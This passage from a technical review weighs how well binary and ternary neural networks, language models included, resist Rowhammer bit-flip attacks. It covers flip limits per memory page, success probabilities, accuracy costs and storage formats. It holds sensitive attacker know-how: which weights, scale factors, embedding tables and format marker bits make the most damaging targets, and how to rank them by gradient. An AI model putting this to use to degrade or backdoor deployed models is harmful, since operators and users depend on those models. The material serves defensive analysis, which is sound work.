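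ResNet-20's 0.27 million binary weights fill about nine pages, so a limit of one flip per page allows only nine flips. That is far fewer than the 89 or 541 flips used by the untargeted attacks, or even the 35.5 used by the targeted one. If the weights sit in the operating system's file cache, an attacker can't add a second flip by moving a page to another frame, because evicting the page discards the first flip and the system reloads a clean copy from disk.

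The limit weakens quickly as networks grow:

| Network | Binary weights | Pages | Flips needed, binary weights only | Flips needed, complete binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 9 | 89 | 1,080 |
| Small VGG | 4.66 million | 143 | 48 | 1,969 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.18 million | 342 | 157 | 666 |

If only their weights are binary, the small VGG and ResNet-18 have more than enough pages for an attacker limited to one flip per page. All three complete binary networks would withstand such an attack, though ResNet-18 only by a factor of two. A ternary language model with a billion weights at two bits each would fill about 61,000 pages, so the limit would hardly constrain an attacker.

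The backdoor team also warns that binary networks may remain vulnerable to fault methods that don't depend on sparse flippable cells. Rakin and colleagues list laser beams and lowered supply voltage among the ways to cause faults. The page limit applies to Rowhammer, not to these methods.

### The odds of landing a fixed list of bits

Abumandour and colleagues give a formula for an attacker who needs r exact bits, each in a different page. Suppose the attacker searches m frames, and each cell is flippable with probability p, independently of the others. Dividing the frames among the r pages gives each chosen bit m/r candidates. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^(m/r), and every one of the r bits must succeed, so

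P = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r.

Searching 1 GiB gives m = 262,144 frames, and the median DDR4 module has p = 33 per million. An attacker who needs one exact bit then succeeds 99.98% of the time. For r = 28, the average flip count He and colleagues reported for an 8-bit ResNet-20, each bit has 9,362 candidate frames and a 26.6% chance of being flipped. The chance of flipping all 28 is 0.266²⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁶.

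This apparent protection depends heavily on how much memory the attacker searches and how vulnerable the module is. Searching 16 GiB on the same module raises the attacker's probability of success to 82%. At the backdoor team's pace, that search would take about eight days, compared with half a day for 1 GiB, but the attacker can do it before the victim loads the model. On the most vulnerable of the 40 modules, searching 1 GiB makes success practically certain.

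### Choosing among bits that can flip

The formula also assumes that the attacker fixes the list first and looks for matching cells afterward. DeepHammer instead searches only among bits that the memory can flip. Abumandour and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulated 1 GiB searches on memory with 0.01 to 10 flippable bits per million. Progressive bit search, which fixes its list in advance, never reduced any of the six networks to chance accuracy. DeepHammer did flip its chosen bits, but on the least vulnerable memory the flips weren't enough to reach chance either.

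Binary weights may suit this second kind of attacker. Every flip in a binary layer changes a weight by the same amount, so many bits may be almost equally useful to flip, whereas an 8-bit network has few good substitutes for a chosen top bit.

By a rough calculation, this could raise the limit for ResNet-20 from nine flips to about 54. The calculation assumes that flipping any one of half the weights in a page would raise the loss. On the median DDR4 module, a frame then has on average 0.54 cells that would make a useful flip. Frames with six are rare, but among 262,144 frames there should be about five for any given page, so the attacker could get roughly six useful flips per page. Measurements on a real machine suggest that several flips per page are realistic. When Abumandour and colleagues steered language models' normalization weights onto four selected frames, 18 to 19 flips landed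 on average, or nearly five per frame.

Fifty-four flips is still fewer than 89, and those 89 were the most damaging that a search of the whole network could find. The attacker in this example would be limited to the useful flips available in the best frames. The last layer would remain well protected because it fills only 80 bytes. The best frame would probably make no more than two or three useful flips there, and turning one class's weights positive takes about 32.

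On the worst DDR4 module, about 68 of a page's bits would flip in an average frame, or about 600 across the nine pages. About half of these flips would help the network, but the attacker could choose frames where more of them do harm. A defender can't assume that nine pages allow only nine flips unless the memory is known to have few flippable cells.

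## Accuracy and memory costs on large models

A small binary network fits into so few memory pages that Rowhammer can reach only a few of its bits. Binary weights also reduce accuracy only slightly if the task is easy. Both advantages shrink as models grow and tasks get harder.

### ResNet-18 on ImageNet

In their 2021 preprint, Rakin and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-18 on three image collections.

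| Dataset | Full precision | Complete binary | Grown binary | Size of grown network relative to binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.2% | 90.14% | 92.9% | 2.1 times |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 76.2% | 66.14% | 72.29% | 3.5 times |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 69.7% | 51.9% | 60.9% | 6.2 times |

On ImageNet, binarizing every layer shrinks the weights from 374 million bits to 11.7 million and lowers accuracy by 17.8 points. Widening the layers recovers nine of those points but increases the size to 73 million bits, an increase the preprint rounds up to 6.5 times. An 8-bit ResNet-18 takes 94 million bits and reaches 69.1% accuracy. The widened network uses 22% less memory than the 8-bit one and is eight points less accurate, but it is far more robust to bit-flip attacks.

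Binarization lowers accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 18 on ImageNet, a loss that grows with the difficulty of the task. The relative increase in mistakes varies less. The complete binary network makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as the full-precision one on CIFAR-10, 1.4 times as many on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 times as many on ImageNet. This is probably because binarization disturbs every class score but changes the answer only where two scores were already close. Harder tasks have more such images, and the full-precision network already gets many of them wrong.

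Limited capacity probably adds to the accuracy loss. The binary network has about 9 bits of weights per training image on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images, and 224 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. The number of classes must matter too, because the loss is 6 points larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, though both have the same number of images.

### The first and last layers

The 2025 paper by Rakin and colleagues gives accuracy both with and without binarizing the first and last layers. The rotated binary network, whose recipe they used, reaches 59.9% on ImageNet when those two layers are not binarized and 51.9% when they are. The two layers hold 4.5% of the weights but account for nearly half of the accuracy loss. The last layer is the more likely cause, since it must distinguish 1,000 classes with only 512 signs per class, but the paper does not test the two layers separately. For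 the grown network the difference is only two points (62.9% against 60.9%), perhaps because its wider layers give each class more signs.

Storing these two layers at higher precision improves accuracy with much less extra memory than growing the network. The layers have about 521,000 weights, and storing them in 8 bits would raise the binary network from 11.7 to about 15.3 million bits. If 8 bits are enough to keep the benefit, the network would gain eight points of accuracy with under 4 million extra bits, whereas growing it adds nine points with 61 million.

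But the attacks described earlier exploit these layers most. A defender could store three copies of both layers and take a majority vote. The whole network would still need only about 24 million bits, a third of the grown network's size. Its middle layers would be less protected, though, because the ungrown network resists flips less well than the grown one.

### Binary against 8-bit at equal memory

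A binary ResNet-18 is a poor choice if accuracy per bit is the only concern. The grown network takes 73 million bits, which is enough to store a 6-bit ResNet-18, and He found no loss on CIFAR-10 when going from 8 bits to 6. An 8-bit MobileNet-V2 has about 3.5 million weights, so it takes roughly 28 million bits, well under half the memory of the grown network. It reached 71.14% in elliothe's log, ten points more than the grown network, but collapsed after a single flip.

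The comparison is somewhat unfair to binary networks, because ResNet-18 was not designed for them. The 2025 paper's accuracy table still covers binary versions of ResNet-18 from 2020 or earlier, with accuracies from 42.7% to 59.9%. It leaves out ReActNet and MeliusNet, two architectures designed for binary weights, which Rakin and colleagues mention as compatible with their growth method but did not test. The 62.9% is therefore only the best result among ResNet-18s, and a binary network with a better design should lose less accuracy. Such a network might not resist bit flips as well, though, because designs that recover accuracy often do so by adding high-precision parameters.

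### Training a ternary language model from the start

Low-bit weights have advanced most in language models. *BitNet*, a paper by Microsoft researchers, replaces a language model's ordinary linear layers with a layer called BitLinear, which trains with restricted weights from the first step. The ternary version works like the training described earlier, with a different rounding rule. It divides each real-valued weight by the average absolute value of the layer's weights, rounds the result to the nearest integer and limits it to between −1 and 1. It also rounds the layer's inputs to 8 bits.

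The four example weights, 0.30, −0.10, 0.02 and −0.18, have an average absolute value of 0.15. BitNet's rule divides each weight by this average, giving 2, −0.67, 0.13 and −1.2, then rounds to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1, giving +1, −1, 0 and −1. It keeps more weights than the 0.7 rule of Li and colleagues, which set both −0.10 and 0.02 to zero. If the weights were normally distributed, BitNet's rule would set about 31% of them to zero. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* counted 42% zeros in the finished 2-billion-parameter BitNet model, so training must pull more weights toward zero than a normal distribution would predict.

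The share of zero weights affects how much one flip can do. It ranges from 30% to 51% across the 29 ternary language models the same paper measured, well below the 74% in a ternary ResNet-18. For a unit with 64 inputs of ±1 and 42% zeros, a typical sum is about 6*a*, which three well-chosen flips of 2*a* cancel. Cancelling a typical sum took two flips in the sparser ResNet-18 and four with binary weights.

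Rounding the weights of a finished model lowers accuracy more than training with rounded weights does, because the finished model depends on differences between weights that rounding removes. If the weights are normally distributed, rounding them to three values gives a squared error of about 19% of the sum of the squared weights, compared with 36% for two values and about 0.01% for 8 bits. Training with ternary weights computes the loss from the rounded values, so the gradient steers the model toward weights that work well after rounding.

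The damage from a bad conversion is easy to overlook. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, an article on a converted model, describes text that stays fluent while the reasoning contradicts itself and structured tool calls can no longer be parsed.

Fine-tuning a finished model under the ternary constraint falls between the two. PrismML, a company that sells very small language models, starts from existing models in this way. The CAT-Q method calibrates on a few sequences without any training, and *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* reports that it has substantially narrowed the gap to trained models.

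### Benchmark results

PrismML's largest test compares its ternary and one-bit versions of Qwen3.6-27B with the original, an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters. The table shows how many points each version loses, using scores that the website gmagazine reprinted. The ternary scores for math, coding and tool use match those in PrismML's model card, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*.

| Skill tested | Score of 16-bit original | Points lost, ternary | Points lost, one-bit |
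|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 95.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| Tool use and agentic tasks | 80.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.2 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Following instructions | 78.5 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 7.4 | 13.0 |
| Average | 85.1 | 4.6 | 9.0 |

Ternary weights cut the stated memory from 54 GB to 5.9 GB, and one-bit weights cut it to 3.9 GB. Math scores fall least, and the one-bit model's largest loss is on tool use. An ordinary 4-bit conversion of the same model averaged 84.99 and took 17.6 GB. A defender who would otherwise use 4 bits therefore loses about 4.5 points by choosing ternary weights, but needs only a third of the memory.

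An ordinary conversion to about 2.8 bits per weight did worse than either. It averaged 72.73 and took up 9.4 GB, while the one-bit model scored higher in less than half the space. It still scored 88.93 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam, but fell to 57.5 on competition math. Studies of the language-model attacks described earlier often measure damage with multiple-choice questions, which could miss this kind of harm.

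The stated memory sizes are a little low. PrismML counts 1.71 bits per weight for the ternary model, which is the theoretical minimum for three values plus a share of the scale factors. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, a paper from Intel, reports that the two-bit format PrismML ships takes 2.125 bits per weight. At that rate, 27 billion weights need about 7.2 GB.

The pattern is similar at 8 billion parameters. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* reports that the ordinary Qwen3 8B averages 79.3 over six tests and that the one-bit model scores 12.7 times as much per gigabyte, which implies an average of about 71. PrismML puts its ternary 8B model five points above the one-bit model, at about 76. These figures are all based on PrismML's own measurements, and it makes both the one-bit and ternary models.

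There is less evidence on models trained with binary or ternary weights from the start. OpenBMB, an open-source group with ties to Tsinghua University, trained four ternary models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. According to a machine-written summary of the group's technical report, *BitCPM-CANN*, they keep 95.7% to 97.2% of full-precision performance across 11 benchmarks. *1 bit is all we need* (2025) trained small language models with entirely binary parameters. One with about twice as many parameters as the standard 32-bit model matched its validation perplexity of 7.47 in roughly a sixteenth of the memory. The 32-bit model had a far lower perplexity on its training data (3.98), a sign that it had overfitted, so it might have outperformed the binary one with more data.

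### How large these models have become

The largest dense model trained from scratch in ternary form appears to be OpenBMB's, with 8 billion parameters. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* also lists Maple, a 20-billion-parameter ternary model that uses only about 1 billion parameters for each word because it activates a few of its many small sub-networks at a time. Its model card, *maple preview*, warns that it may do poorly on agentic tasks. Models converted to ternary form are much larger, up to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, the page for the 2-billion-parameter model, mentions a 100-billion-parameter variant but gives only its generation speed, not its accuracy.

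A model labeled "1.58-bit" can still store many of its parameters at higher precision. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) studied a model that keeps its embedding table in 16-bit floating point. This table turns each of 248,320 possible tokens into a list of numbers. On disk the model averages about 6.47 bits per parameter, which implies that roughly a third of its parameters and four fifths of its bits are in 16-bit form.

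An embedding table left at higher precision is an attractive target for an attacker. The model uses the same table to score every possible next token, so a large enough change to one entry could make one token much more or less likely almost everywhere. Bonsai 27B avoids this by making its embeddings ternary too, though its image-processing part uses 4-bit weights.

### Fault tests

There seems to be no published bit-flip attack or random-fault test on a ternary or one-bit large language model. The nearest evidence comes from *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories*, in which Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in two binary versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model that classifies text. They were studying memory that runs at low voltage to save power and makes errors as a result.

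Gao and colleagues tested two models, BinaryBERT and BiT, by flipping up to 10% of the weight bits at random, five times at each rate. They left the scale factors unchanged. BinaryBERT had to decide whether a passage answers a question, and BiT had to label sentences as positive or negative. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model and activations | Clean accuracy | Effect of flipping 10% of weight bits |
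|---|---|---|
| BinaryBERT, 8-bit | 91.2% | falls to 50% |
| BinaryBERT, 4-bit | 90.6% | falls to 66% |
| BiT, 8-bit | 90% | loses 12 points |
| BiT, 4-bit | 90% | loses 7 points |
| BiT, 1-bit | 85% | loses 3.7 points |

Error rates of up to 2% barely affected the models, and the 4-bit BinaryBERT held up until 5%. BERT has about 85 million weights in these layers, so a binary version with a 2% error rate has about 1.7 million wrong signs. For comparison, *SANAI* (2026), a defense that embeds error-correcting codes in the weights, reports that an 8% error rate raised the perplexity of an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B to a million.

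The results agree with the earlier argument that coarse activations absorb errors. The 1-bit BiT lost the least accuracy but started five points lower, so even at a 10% error rate the 4-bit version was slightly more accurate (about 83% against 81%).

Errors did the most harm in the first of the two large layers that follow each attention step. More than two thirds of that layer's outputs are normally negative, and the activation function sets them to zero. Bit flips change the sign of some outputs, and therefore which ones the function sets to zero.

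Gao and colleagues then looked for the weights worth protecting. They ranked each weight by

|ΔL| ≈ 2*a* · |∂L/∂w|,

the size of a flip times the gradient, and used a search to divide the protection among the layers. With 10% of all bits flipped, perfect protection of the top 5% of weights brought the 1-bit BiT almost back to its clean accuracy. Protecting 20% raised the 8-bit BinaryBERT by 37 points. To avoid storing a list of protected positions, they reordered the rows and columns of the weight matrices so that the important ones came first, which leaves the network's output unchanged. An error-correcting code over the first rows and columns then added 7.5% to the memory when it covered 5% of the weights.

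An attacker could use the same formula to pick targets, since it is close to the first step of progressive bit search. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the damage, which helps a defender who can protect only some of them. It also means that chosen flips should do far more harm than random ones.

Large inputs are another reason for doubt. Liu and Chen linked the worst single flips in ordinary language models to them, and ternary weights do not remove them. In a BitNet layer, 8-bit inputs can reach 127 steps. Suppose one input is at 127 and the other 2,000 are at about 1. With 42% of the weights at zero, the rest of the sum is typically about 34*a*, while reversing the weight on the large input moves the sum by 254*a*, more than seven times as much. Ternary models may learn to avoid such extreme inputs, and anyone with a released model could check by recording the inputs to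 each layer.

Attackers can also target the scale factors. In PrismML's two-bit format, every 128 weights share a 16-bit scale factor. The 27-billion-parameter model has about 211 million scale factors, which make up 5.9% of the bits.

### Retraining, software and speed

Training from scratch in ternary form requires a full training run for each model. The ternary constraint adds little to that run, about 4.5% for OpenBMB, according to the summary of its report. Falcon, a family of open models, gets both a 16-bit and a ternary model from the same training run at 1 and 3 billion parameters. A developer who was going to train a model anyway can therefore get a ternary version with little extra compute. Everyone else has to convert an existing model and accept the losses described above.

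The security of ternary weights also depends on the software that runs them. Common tools do not compute with packed ternary weights and may unpack them into a wider format first. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026) describes the standard approach as treating ternary weights like ordinary floating-point values. If the copy in memory during inference is 16-bit floating point, the protection is lost, because flipping one exponent bit can again make a weight very large.

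Storing one weight per byte is also unsafe. In *TernaryLM* (2026), the 32-bit model takes 528 MB and the "1.58-bit" one takes 132 MB, or eight bits per weight. If those bytes are ordinary signed integers, flipping the top bit of a zero gives −128. A defender has to check how the weights are stored in memory while the model runs, because the label on the file may not reflect this.

PrismML says that its 27-billion-parameter model runs directly from packed weights without expanding them to 16 bits, but this needs special code. For the 8-billion-parameter version, PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 8B gguf* states that the main version of llama.cpp does not yet support the format and points users to the company's own copy. An example command on the same page loads a 16-bit file instead.

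Without dedicated routines, ternary weights bring little gain in speed. *TernaryLM* reports 106.3 tokens per second with ternary weights and 105.0 with 32-bit weights. With dedicated routines, Microsoft reports speed-ups of 1.4 to 5.1 times on ARM processors and 2.4 to 6.2 times on x86, with 55% to 82% less energy.

On two consumer processors, Intel's team found that llama.cpp's format, which packs five weights into each byte, ran 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast as the two-bit format in PrismML's copy of the program. The packed format is less safe, however, because one bit flip can change five weights at once. Intel's own two-bit routines remove this conflict between speed and safety, running up to 1.78 times as fast as the packed format.

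*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* also proposes a new layout, BITCOS, which speeds up generation by up to 1.27 times over those two-bit routines. It stores one bit per weight to mark whether the weight is nonzero, plus a list of signs for the nonzero weights. The decoder finds each sign by counting the nonzero weights before it. Flipping one marker bit therefore shifts the count by one, and every later nonzero weight takes its neighbor's sign until the count restarts. If the count restarts only once per column of 4,096 weights, a flip halfway down would reverse about 600 signs, assuming 42% zeros and random signs. In the two-bit format, a flip can change only one weight unless it hits a scale factor.

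The memory that ternary weights save could be used for a different defense, which is to store three copies of the whole model and take a majority vote among them. Three two-bit copies of the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 21.5 GB, less than the 27 GB of one 8-bit copy. Reading all three copies for each token would be slow, because memory traffic already limits generation speed on most of the machines Intel tested. Comparing them every few minutes would slow generation much less, but a damaged model could keep running until the next check.
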